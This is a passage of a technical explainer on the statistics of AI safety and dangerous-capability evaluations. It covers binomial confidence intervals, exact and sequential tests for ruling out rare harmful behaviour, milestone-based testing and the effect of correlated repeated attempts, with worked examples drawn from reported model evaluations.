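The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have exactly the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases where the prior did not match, such as models that usually do badly, and found that Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal interval. A more important limitation for safety work is that 92.5% is an average over all possible rates. As the table shows, the normal interval's coverage can be far below its average when the true rate is low, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities often hope to find low rates.

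Miller recommends the normal approximation as the standard method. The central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with "a large number of questions" and scores of finite variance, so the method works for partial credit as well as pass-or-fail scores. It also extends easily to groups of related questions and to comparisons between models. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals apply only to pass-or-fail results from independent trials. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases.

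Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They disagree with Miller mainly about which method should be the default. They argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions the approximation needs, and that the alternatives are no harder to use and do no worse on large samples. Miller's illustrations include a coding test with 164 questions, a size at which the two recommendations differ.

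In that range, the choice of interval matters only if the rate is extreme. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite. If the challenges were independent, the normal interval would be 31.7% to 44.4% and the Wilson interval 32.0% to 44.5%, which is no practical difference. If a model had solved only 2 of the 226, the upper limit would be 2.1% by the normal formula and 3.2% by Wilson's, so the choice of formula would determine whether the limit exceeded a policy threshold of 3%.

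### Which interval to use

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". But Clopper–Pearson is the only one of the three whose coverage is at least the stated level for every true rate.

Because of that guarantee, a Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than a Wilson or Jeffreys interval. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) puts the difference at about 1/n, almost regardless of the true rate. With 20 trials this is about 5 percentage points, which matches the example, where the Clopper–Pearson interval is 43.8 points wide and the Wilson interval is 38.6. With 200 trials the difference is about half a point. An evaluator who wants an interval only 5 points wide needs about 40 more trials with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys.

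The approximate methods also have a drawback, because their coverage can fall below the stated level. Thulin found that with 250 trials and true rates from 1% to 99%, the coverage of a 95% Jeffreys interval can fall to about 88% and that of a Wilson interval to about 93%. Defenders of these methods reply that coverage should be right on average, and that the worst cases occur at rates close to 0 or 1, which may be of no interest. In safety evaluations, however, these are often the rates of most interest.

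It is reasonable to use the Wilson interval to describe a score and the Clopper–Pearson interval to support a claim that a rate is above or below a threshold. An error in such a claim could lead to a false clearance, so the Clopper–Pearson guarantee justifies a few extra points of width. The Beta posterior is the best choice if decision-makers want the probability that a model's rate is over the threshold, provided the evaluator reports the prior. The normal interval is adequate for hundreds of trials or more if the rate is well away from 0 and 1. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest` function computes the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals and runs the exact test described next.

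### Testing the score against the threshold

To rule out a rate of 50% or more, the evaluator takes that as the null hypothesis and asks how often a model right at the threshold would do as badly as this one. The exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of 0 to 7 successes in 20 trials at a rate of 50%:

p = Σ C(20, i) × 0.5²⁰ for i = 0 to 7 = 137,980/1,048,576 ≈ 0.13.

Here C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of 20. For n tasks and another threshold t, the terms are C(n, i) × tⁱ × (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. A model with a true success rate of 50% would score this low or lower 13% of the time, so the evaluator cannot rule out that rate at the 5% level.

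The exact test always agrees with a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. The 95% upper confidence bound is 55.8%, the rate at which 7 or fewer successes would have a probability of 5%. This is lower than the 59.2% at the top of the two-sided interval because the one-sided bound puts all 5% of the error on one side. An evaluator who instead checks whether the two-sided 95% interval excludes the threshold is running a stricter test, with a 2.5% error rate.

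Thulin leaves one-sided versions of the normal and Wilson intervals out of his comparison because they perform so poorly. If the model had succeeded at 6 tasks instead of 7, the p-value would be 2.5% by the normal method and 3.7% by Wilson's, so both would rule out a rate of 50%. The exact p-value would be 5.8%, which is too high to rule it out.

The exact test therefore requires 5 or fewer successes. Since successes come in whole numbers, the evaluator cannot set the false-clearance rate at exactly 5%. At the threshold, the chance of 5 or fewer successes is 2.1%, and the chance of 6 or fewer is 5.8%.

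Suppose the model's true success rate is 35%. The power of the test is the probability of 5 or fewer successes at that rate, which is only about 25%. The evaluation would fail to rule out 50% about three times out of four, even though the true rate is 15 points lower. The evaluator could have calculated this before running any tasks.

| True success rate | Probability that 20 trials rule out 50% |
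|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 62% |
| 35% | 25% |
| 50% | 2% (false clearance) |

Twenty tasks are enough for 80% power if the evaluator expects a success rate of 20% or less, but the evaluator would need about 70 if the true rate is 35%. With 20 tasks, also clearing the model at 6 successes would raise the power at that rate to 42%, but the false-clearance rate would be 5.8%. That might be reasonable, but only if the evaluator decides on it before seeing the result.

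### When every run succeeds

If a model succeeds in every run, the normal interval is useless, but the exact lower bound is easy to calculate without software. A model with success rate p succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which that probability is 5%, so

lower bound = 0.05^(1/k).

Ten successes in 10 runs give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 74% on the success rate. A model that succeeds three-quarters of the time would get a perfect score in slightly more than 1 in 20 sets of 10 runs. Five straight successes are enough to show that the rate is above 50%, but showing that it is above 90% takes 29. The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the success rate when a model fails every run.

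GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in 12 out of 12 runs. The earlier figure of roughly 78% comes from applying the lower-bound formula to that result. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs.

| Model | Result | 95% lower bound | p-value against a rate of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% | 0.02% |
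| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% | 0.05% |

The one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound for 12 successes out of 12 is 82%, which is too high. A model with an 82% success rate has about a 9% chance of 12 straight successes, rather than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which was halted by an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving the run out is fair if the fault had nothing to do with how the attack was going. The two may be related, because longer runs have more time to hit a fault (GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours), and the longest runs may be the ones in which the model is struggling. Counting the halted run as a failure, the most pessimistic treatment, gives 11 successes out of 12 and lowers the bound to 66%. The rate is still clearly above 50%, so the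 choice does not affect the conclusion here.

Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so their pass rates give no reason to think that one is better than the other. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. When every run succeeds, comparing time and cost can be more informative than doing more runs.

The 78% bound covers only the variation between runs on this network, under the conditions of the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. A model that had to break in from outside, or avoid active defenders, might succeed less often. But AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since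 the models' abilities probably go further than this test could show.

The bound is also weak evidence about other networks. If the estimand is the share of well-defended company networks that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over, AISI has a sample of one network, which the model took over. Even if AISI had picked that network at random from all such networks, the formula with k = 1 would give a lower bound of only 5%. Another hundred runs on Zero Energy would not raise this bound, but a few runs on each of several new networks could.

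## Showing that a capability or behaviour is below a threshold

When a model fails every trial, the evaluator can put an upper bound on its success rate, just as success in every trial gives a lower bound. For thresholds of 1% or less, even 50 or 100 failed trials are not enough to show that the rate is below the threshold. The same methods work for capabilities and behaviour, so an "event" below means either a success at a dangerous task or an instance of undesirable behaviour, and a "clean run" is a set of trials with no events. The calculations assume that trials are independent.

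### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a policy sets a threshold of 1%. A model with exactly that rate gets through one trial without an event 99% of the time, and through n trials with probability 0.99ⁿ. The evaluator needs enough trials to bring this probability down to α, the false-clearance rate that the policy accepts. For a threshold p₀, solving (1 − p₀)ⁿ = α gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

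So 299 clean trials rule out a rate of 1% or more at the 5% level.

Solving the same equation for the rate gives an exact 95% upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, because some surgeons were claiming zero mortality based on a run of operations without a death.

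| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | almost 0 | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 37% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean trials. Lowering the threshold tenfold requires about ten times as many trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs.

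A Bayesian bound can overstate the evidence from a run with no events, because the prior then has a large effect on the result. After 299 trials with no events, the 95% upper bound is 0.99% with a uniform prior but 0.64% with the Jeffreys prior, although statisticians regard both priors as neutral. With the Jeffreys prior, an evaluator could conclude that a model's rate is below 1% after about 190 trials with no events, yet a model with a true rate of 1% would pass that test 15% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warns that priors meant to be neutral can conflict, and recommends putting all the available information into the prior. That works well for a private decision, but a developer defending a safety claim should use the exact bound.

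### Allowing for a few events

Safe models often fail under a plan that allows no events. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has at least one event in 299 trials about 26% of the time. Adding trials while still allowing no events makes this worse. With 1,000 trials, the same model would fail about 63% of the time.

The remedy is to allow a small number of events, c, and increase the number of trials to compensate. A model with rate p then passes with probability

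Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i = 0 to c.

For each c, the evaluator looks for the smallest n that keeps this probability at or below 5% when p is 1%.

| Plan | Passes at a true rate of 1% (false clearance) | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no events | 5.0% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 trials, at most 1 event | 5.0% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 trials, at most 2 events | 5.0% | 39% | 97% |

All three plans give the same protection against passing a model at the threshold. The plans with more trials are much less likely to fail a model with a true rate of 0.1%, but none of them reliably passes a model with a true rate of 0.5%. Passing such a model 80% of the time would take about 1,940 trials, with up to 12 events allowed.

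If a policy sets a maximum rate of dangerous events, a model that does something dangerous twice in 628 trials may still be well below that rate. If the policy forbids even one success, a single confirmed event means the model fails, and the evaluator doesn't need an acceptance plan. Grading errors are another reason to allow some events. If an automated grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, a model that never misbehaves will still fail the 299-trial plan about a quarter of the time, unless someone checks each flagged output.

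Manufacturers have long used plans like these to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, from a quality-control textbook, calls the chance of accepting a bad batch the customer's risk, usually set at 10%, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, usually set at 5%. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should not copy these defaults, because they allow a higher chance of wrongly clearing a model than of wrongly failing one. The textbook's operating characteristic curve is more useful. It plots the probability of passing against the true rate, so a reader can see which models a plan would let through. The rows of the table give this probability at three true rates.

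### Adding trials after seeing the results

Suppose an evaluator plans 299 trials and sees one event. It is tempting to extend the run to 473 trials, since one event is acceptable in a test of that size, and then to 628 if a second event occurs. Each of these plans has a false-clearance rate of 5% on its own. Used one after another, they give a model with a true rate of 1% three chances to pass:

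| Stage | Chance of passing for the first time at this stage |
|---|---|
| No events in 299 trials | 5.0% |
| One event in 473 | 2.6% |
| Two events in 628 | 1.8% |
| Total | 9.3% |

The evaluator's reported error rate of 5% is therefore only about half the true one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) warns of the same problem in robotics, where researchers who extend a fixed-size test risk "inadvertent p-hacking". The true error rate keeps growing with each further check of the data. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

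An evaluator can check the results early if they plan the checks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. This is called a group-sequential design. For the 1% threshold, the evaluator could run 368 trials and clear the model if there are no events. If there is exactly one event, the evaluator runs another 129 trials and clears the model if there are no more. If there are two or more events in the first 368 trials, the model does not pass. If the true rate is 1%, each route to clearance has a probability of about 2.5%, so the total chance of wrongly clearing the model is about 5%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time, as with the 473-trial plan, but needs only about 400 trials on average.

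Clinical researchers often use standard boundaries for staged designs. Pocock's boundary applies the same significance level at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires much stronger evidence at early looks. With two looks and an overall two-sided level of 5%, Pocock's boundary is about 2.9% at each look, and O'Brien and Fleming's is about 0.5% at the first and 4.8% at the second. According to the textbook on sampling plans, staged designs are hard to use when each result takes a long time. This is a serious drawback for laboratory studies of biological uplift, but a much smaller one for automated tests that an evaluator can resume the same day.

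### Testing one trial at a time

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945, allows a decision after every trial. The evaluator chooses two rates to distinguish, here the 1% threshold and a comfortably safe rate of 0.1%. After each trial, the evaluator compares how probable the outcome was under each rate and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running score:

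- A clean trial has probability 0.999 at the safe rate and 0.99 at the threshold, so it adds ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.00905.
- An event has probability 0.001 at the safe rate and 0.01 at the threshold, so it adds ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ −2.303.

The stopping limits depend on the error rates the evaluator will accept, as the engineering notes *Sequential Acceptance Testing* explain. If the evaluator accepts a 5% rate for each type of error, they clear the model when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.944 and stop without clearing it when the score falls to −2.944.

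| Trials so far | Events | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.90 | Continue |
| 101 | 1 | −1.40 | Continue |
| 150 | 2 | −3.27 | Stop without clearing |
| 326 | 0 | 2.95 | Clear |
| 581 | 1 | 2.95 | Clear |

If no events occur, the score is just below the limit after 325 trials, and the model passes on the 326th. Each event increases the number of event-free trials needed by 2.303/0.00905 ≈ 254.

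This test clears a model with a rate of 0.1% about 98% of the time, after an average of about 415 trials. That is about a third fewer than the fixed plan with nearly the same error rates, which uses 628 trials and allows up to two events. A model with a rate of 1% usually fails sooner, after about 250 trials on average. The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two chosen rates. At around 0.4%, it needs more than 500 trials on average, and some runs last much longer. An evaluator can set a maximum number of trials and refuse clearance if the test reaches it, which cannot increase the false-clearance rate.

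*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) evaluates claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability by using a one-sided test of whether its success rate is below a policy's threshold. The paper derives exact tests and power curves for a fixed number of trials. If the model lacks the capability, the paper's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same error rates. The paper also finds that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support negative findings at the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

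The reduction in trials depends on the fixed plan used for comparison. If a model never succeeds, the SPRT above clears it after 326 trials, about half as many as the 628-trial plan, but the simple 299-trial plan would clear it sooner. A sequential test is most useful when the evaluator expects an occasional event, or wants to stop quickly if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Guarantees that hold at every look

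Wald's limits are approximate, and the false-clearance rate in this example is about 5.1%. Raising the upper limit slightly, to ln(1/0.05) ≈ 2.996, guarantees a rate of at most 5% however often the evaluator looks at the data and whenever they stop. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the idea as a bet against the null hypothesis. In this example, the evaluator starts with $1 and bets that the model is safe. Each clean trial multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each event divides it by 10. If the true rate is 1%, the game is fair, and if it is higher, the evaluator loses money on average. In both cases, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. Reaching $20 takes 332 clean trials, compared with 299 for the fixed plan, but the evaluator can stop or continue at any time.

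*agent-risk* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to certify that an AI agent's harm rate is below a limit. The evaluator updates the score after each harmful or harmless outcome and stops trying to certify the agent if the score falls too low. Under both this rule and the SPRT, one run can contain several harmful actions with the same cause. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for factory inspection, handles the same problem by counting each item only as conforming or not. An evaluator can likewise count a run with several harmful actions as one event.

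Not every anytime-valid method is suitable for rare events. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a stated overall probability. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another, and stops once the interval lies entirely above or below the permitted rate. After n trials, its interval extends

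√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the observed rate, where δ is the error rate. With δ at 5% and no events, this takes about 32,300 trials to rule out a rate of 1%, almost 100 times as many as the betting method. The formula has to work for any rate, so it takes no advantage of the fact that results vary much less when events are rare.

Other tools stop early to avoid running trials that would add little to the estimate. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, which ends a run when the estimate is precise enough or the interval has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without affecting the scores. It collects more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be the most important result of the evaluation. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports an 80% reduction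 in computation on a leaderboard of models that handle images and text, if users accept an interval 2.5 points wide. That is precise enough to rank models, but not to show whether a rate is below 1%. To decide that, the evaluator needs a stopping rule with a known false-clearance rate.

### How much evidence a clean run provides

A false-clearance rate describes the procedure, but decision-makers may also want to know how much a particular result should change their view of the model. The likelihood ratio measures this by comparing how probable the result is under two candidate rates. For example, suppose the threshold is 1%. A run of 299 clean trials is 15 times as probable at a rate of 0.1% as at the threshold, but only 4.5 times as probable at 0.5%. It is therefore strong evidence that the model is far below the threshold rather than at it, but much weaker evidence that the model is slightly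 below.

Kaur compares each rate with half that rate, because the improvement safety reports most often claim is a 50% reduction. On a test with 520 prompts, the likelihood ratios are:

| Rates compared | No events | One event |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
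| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

A clean run is stronger evidence than one observed event when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence when it is below that. A model with a rate of 0.13% would produce about 0.7 events in 520 trials on average. In the top two rows, the higher rate would produce several events, so even a single event is a surprisingly good result. In the bottom row, both rates would usually produce a clean run, so a clean run provides almost no evidence for either.

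The evaluator can work out in advance how many clean trials would provide a chosen amount of evidence. If a result must be at least L times as probable at half the threshold as at the threshold itself, the number needed is approximately 2 ln(L)/p₀. Kaur's exact figures are:

| Threshold | Likelihood ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
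| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most an evaluator could feasibly run. At that limit, a clean run cannot reach even a ratio of 2 for rates below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and use other kinds of evidence.

The limit of 100,000 trials is reasonable for short prompts whose responses a machine can grade, but far too high for long, expensive agent tasks. If an evaluator can run only 100 attempts, the lowest rate at which a clean run reaches a ratio of 2 is about 1.4%, and with ten attempts it is about 13%. For the most expensive evaluations, Kaur's boundary is therefore well above many of the rates that a policy might require evaluators to rule out.

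The threshold also depends on what counts as an event. If graders flag partial progress towards a harmful output, events become more common and the evaluator can learn more from each trial. The threshold must then change, because a 0.1% rate of partial progress is less dangerous than a 0.1% rate of complete success.

### Testing a long task in steps

Evaluators can also reduce the number of trials by dividing a long task into milestones. They start the model from a prepared state at each milestone and test whether it can reach the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what a clean run on every milestone shows about the whole task.

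In one example, a task is split into four milestones, and the model fails all ten trials at each. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case is a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone, since a model with that rate would fail all 40 trials about 2.5% of the time. Its chance of passing all four milestones would be 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. If the evaluator had instead run the whole task 40 times without a success, the upper bound would be 8.8%.

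An attacker can try more than once, and the risk then depends on what happens after a failure. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the 40 clean trials support the claim that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the same data support that claim for only 10 attempts. An intruder who keeps a foothold in a network after a failed step is closer to the second case, so an evaluator who assumed a full reset could greatly underestimate the risk.

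The method also relies on assumptions that the trials do not test. One is that the model cannot skip a milestone or take another route. Another is that its chance of passing each milestone in real use never exceeds the rate measured from the prepared state. This must hold whatever happened earlier in the attempt, not just on average. Suppose the model finds an approach that works at every step in 5% of attempts, and fails at every step in the rest. If there are two milestones, each has a measured success rate of 5%, and multiplying the rates gives 0.25%, but the model completes the task in 5% of attempts. Evaluators can check for this problem by running some attempts from beginning to end.

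### Positive controls and adaptive campaigns

A faulty tool or a poor prompt can prevent any model from showing a capability or behaviour in a test, and running more trials with the same fault only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability or behaviour. A positive control, which runs the same procedure on a model known to have the capability, reduces this uncertainty by showing how often the procedure detects it.

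In Kaur's earlier example, a campaign flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a clean result favours the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by 9 to 1. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Clean results from two independent campaigns give a ratio of 81 to 1. If the campaign instead flagged 85% of acceptable models, even five clean repetitions would give only about 7.6 to 1. Improving a procedure's ability to distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones can therefore take much less effort than adding prompts.

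The detection rate is an estimate, usually based on few control runs. If a procedure detects the control in 9 of 10 campaigns, the observed rate is 90%, but the exact one-sided 95% lower bound is only 61%. At that lower bound, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, one campaign that finds nothing favours the acceptable hypothesis by only 2.3 to 1. The control should also resemble the model under test, since a procedure that works on a cooperative older model may miss a capability that a newer model expresses differently.

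In an adaptive campaign, an expert chooses each prompt in light of the previous answers. Suppose the expert sends 100 prompts and never gets a harmful output. Treating these as 100 independent trials would wrongly give an upper bound of 3%. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because each prompt depends on those before it and the expert may have followed one unproductive idea throughout. The upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is then 95%, so the result is weak evidence without a positive control. To add a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with another operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign.

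Zhou and colleagues show that individual observations in an adaptive campaign can support a valid conclusion if the evaluator changes the hypothesis. Their null hypothesis is that the model meets a performance standard on every sufficiently common group of inputs. If so, the model meets the standard on whichever of these groups the evaluator chooses next, so a betting test remains valid even when the choices depend on earlier results. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the model falls short of the standard on at least one of these groups.

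Passing the audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues test a separate hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a weakness within a set budget of observations. They prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the budget runs out, because the remaining observations might still reveal a weakness. Even after the budget is used up, a pass means only that this strategy found no weakness, unless there is reason to believe it would have found one if one existed.

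The experiments compared several ways of choosing what to test, using a simulated model that did badly on some chemistry questions. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could detect it in 15 to 25 observations. Audits using strategies fixed in advance, such as sampling evenly across known subject groups, often missed the weakness and passed the model.

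## Repeated attempts and related tasks

Good tasks are expensive to build, so evaluators usually run a model several times on each one. Suppose an evaluator has 40 attack tasks and runs a model 10 times on each. The model always solves 10 tasks, never solves another 10, and solves the remaining 20 about half the time, for an overall success rate of 50%. If the 400 attempts were independent trials, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from 45% to 55%.

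That interval is far too narrow for a claim about attack tasks of this kind in general, because another 40 tasks might include 15 that the model always solves, or only 5.

### Variation between tasks and between attempts

The result of an attempt depends on which task the evaluator happened to include and on luck during that attempt. Miller separates the two. Let x be the model's true success rate on a randomly chosen task, and σ² the variance between attempts at one task, which for pass-or-fail results is x(1 − x). With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the overall score is

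(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n,

where E[σ²] is the average of σ² over tasks.

In the example, half the tasks have a success rate of 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from the mean, and the other half are at the mean. Var(x) is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The tasks with rates of 0 or 1 have no variation between attempts, and the others have a variance of 0.25, so E[σ²] is also 0.125. The standard error is √((0.125 + 0.0125)/40), or 5.9 points, and the interval runs from 38.5% to 61.5%.

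Further attempts shrink only the second term. The effective sample size in the last column is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision.

| Design | Total attempts | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 attempt each | 40 | 7.9 points | 40 |
| 40 tasks, 2 attempts each | 80 | 6.8 | 53 |
| 40 tasks, 10 attempts each | 400 | 5.9 | 73 |
| 40 tasks, 100 attempts each | 4,000 | 5.6 | 79 |
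| 80 tasks, 5 attempts each | 400 | 4.3 | 133 |
| 400 tasks, 1 attempt each | 400 | 2.5 | 400 |

Going from 10 to 100 attempts per task takes 3,600 more attempts and reduces the standard error by 0.3 points. Miller recommends adding attempts only until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x). In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third compared with one attempt, four cut it by a half and six by five-ninths. The reduction in this example can't exceed two-thirds, however many attempts are added.

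If the evaluator can also build new tasks, the best number of attempts per task for a fixed budget is

K = √(E[σ²]/Var(x) × cost of a new task / cost of an attempt).

In the example, if a new task costs as much as 25 attempts, the best number of attempts per task is 5. Making 10 attempts per task for the same total money would raise the standard error only slightly, from 5.7 to 5.9 points. When an attempt costs as much as a new task, as it might with a long agent run, one attempt at each of many tasks is best.

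An evaluator who cares only about accuracy on these 40 tasks (benchmark accuracy) can leave out Var(x), which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. The simple formula's standard error of 2.5 points is wrong for either purpose.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are, to remove the variation between attempts. In one example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero turns every success rate into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated attempts cannot reduce this variance. Changing the temperature also means that the test no longer measures the model as people use it.

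### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the trials in a group are. For repeated attempts at a task it is the share of the variance that lies between tasks, Var(x)/(Var(x) + E[σ²]), which is 0.5 in the example. With m trials in each group, the variance is larger than for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

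The effective sample size is 400 divided by 5.5, or about 73. It can never exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, which here is 80, however many attempts the evaluator makes.

Ignoring the design effect can lead to a false clearance. The simple formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 54.1%, so an evaluator using it would clear the model under a policy with a 55% threshold. The correct bound is 59.6%, which is above the threshold. On data like these, an evaluator using the simple formula would clear a model exactly at the threshold about 24% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

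Correlations this high are realistic for agents. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time on average, ρ would be about two-thirds, and METR's six attempts per task would give as much information as about 1.4 independent trials. The true ρ is probably a little lower, because a task solved on all six attempts may still have a success rate below 100%. At a success rate of 80%, the model has about a one-in-four chance of solving a task six times in a row.

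Even low correlations matter when groups are large. Test suites for harmful requests often contain many variants of a few templates. In Kaur's example, each template has 25 prompts and ρ is only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the prompts provide 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts.

### Clean runs on related tasks

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a run with no successes. About 300 independent clean trials rule out a rate of 1%. Suppose the 300 trials are instead 10 attempts at each of 30 tasks. The beta-binomial model describes such data by giving every task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. With an average rate of 1%, it gives these chances of a clean run:

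| ρ | Chance of no successes in 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 41% |

If ρ is 0.5, the evaluator needs 103 tasks with 10 attempts each to bring the chance back down to 5%.

Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. In this example, the shortcut would give 20% and 58% instead of 12% and 41%. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts, along with a second interval that models the correlation.

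The evaluator can get a cruder bound without estimating ρ by counting each task as one trial, which succeeds if any of its 10 attempts succeeds. If the model fails every attempt on 30 tasks, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that it would solve at most 9.5% of such tasks within 10 attempts. Its average success rate per attempt can be no higher than that. By comparison, treating all 300 attempts as independent gives a bound of 1%. The cruder bound still requires the tasks themselves to be independent.

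### An unclear unit of analysis

A published result can omit information that readers need to make these corrections. In Kaur's example, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts in 2023. According to the model card, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of them. That is 1.2% of the prompts, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those responses were harmful.

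The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive individual responses. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever any of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. If it counted a prompt only when the responses were harmful on average, the true figure could be higher, because some of the other 324 prompts may also have produced harmful responses. According to the card, one of the four prompts affected the model in about half of its responses, which suggests strong correlation between responses to the same prompt but gives no estimate of ρ.

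This was an early disclosure, but Kaur found similar gaps in a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials, and no document reported the correlation between trials, although a developer that has run the test already has these numbers.

### Clustered standard errors

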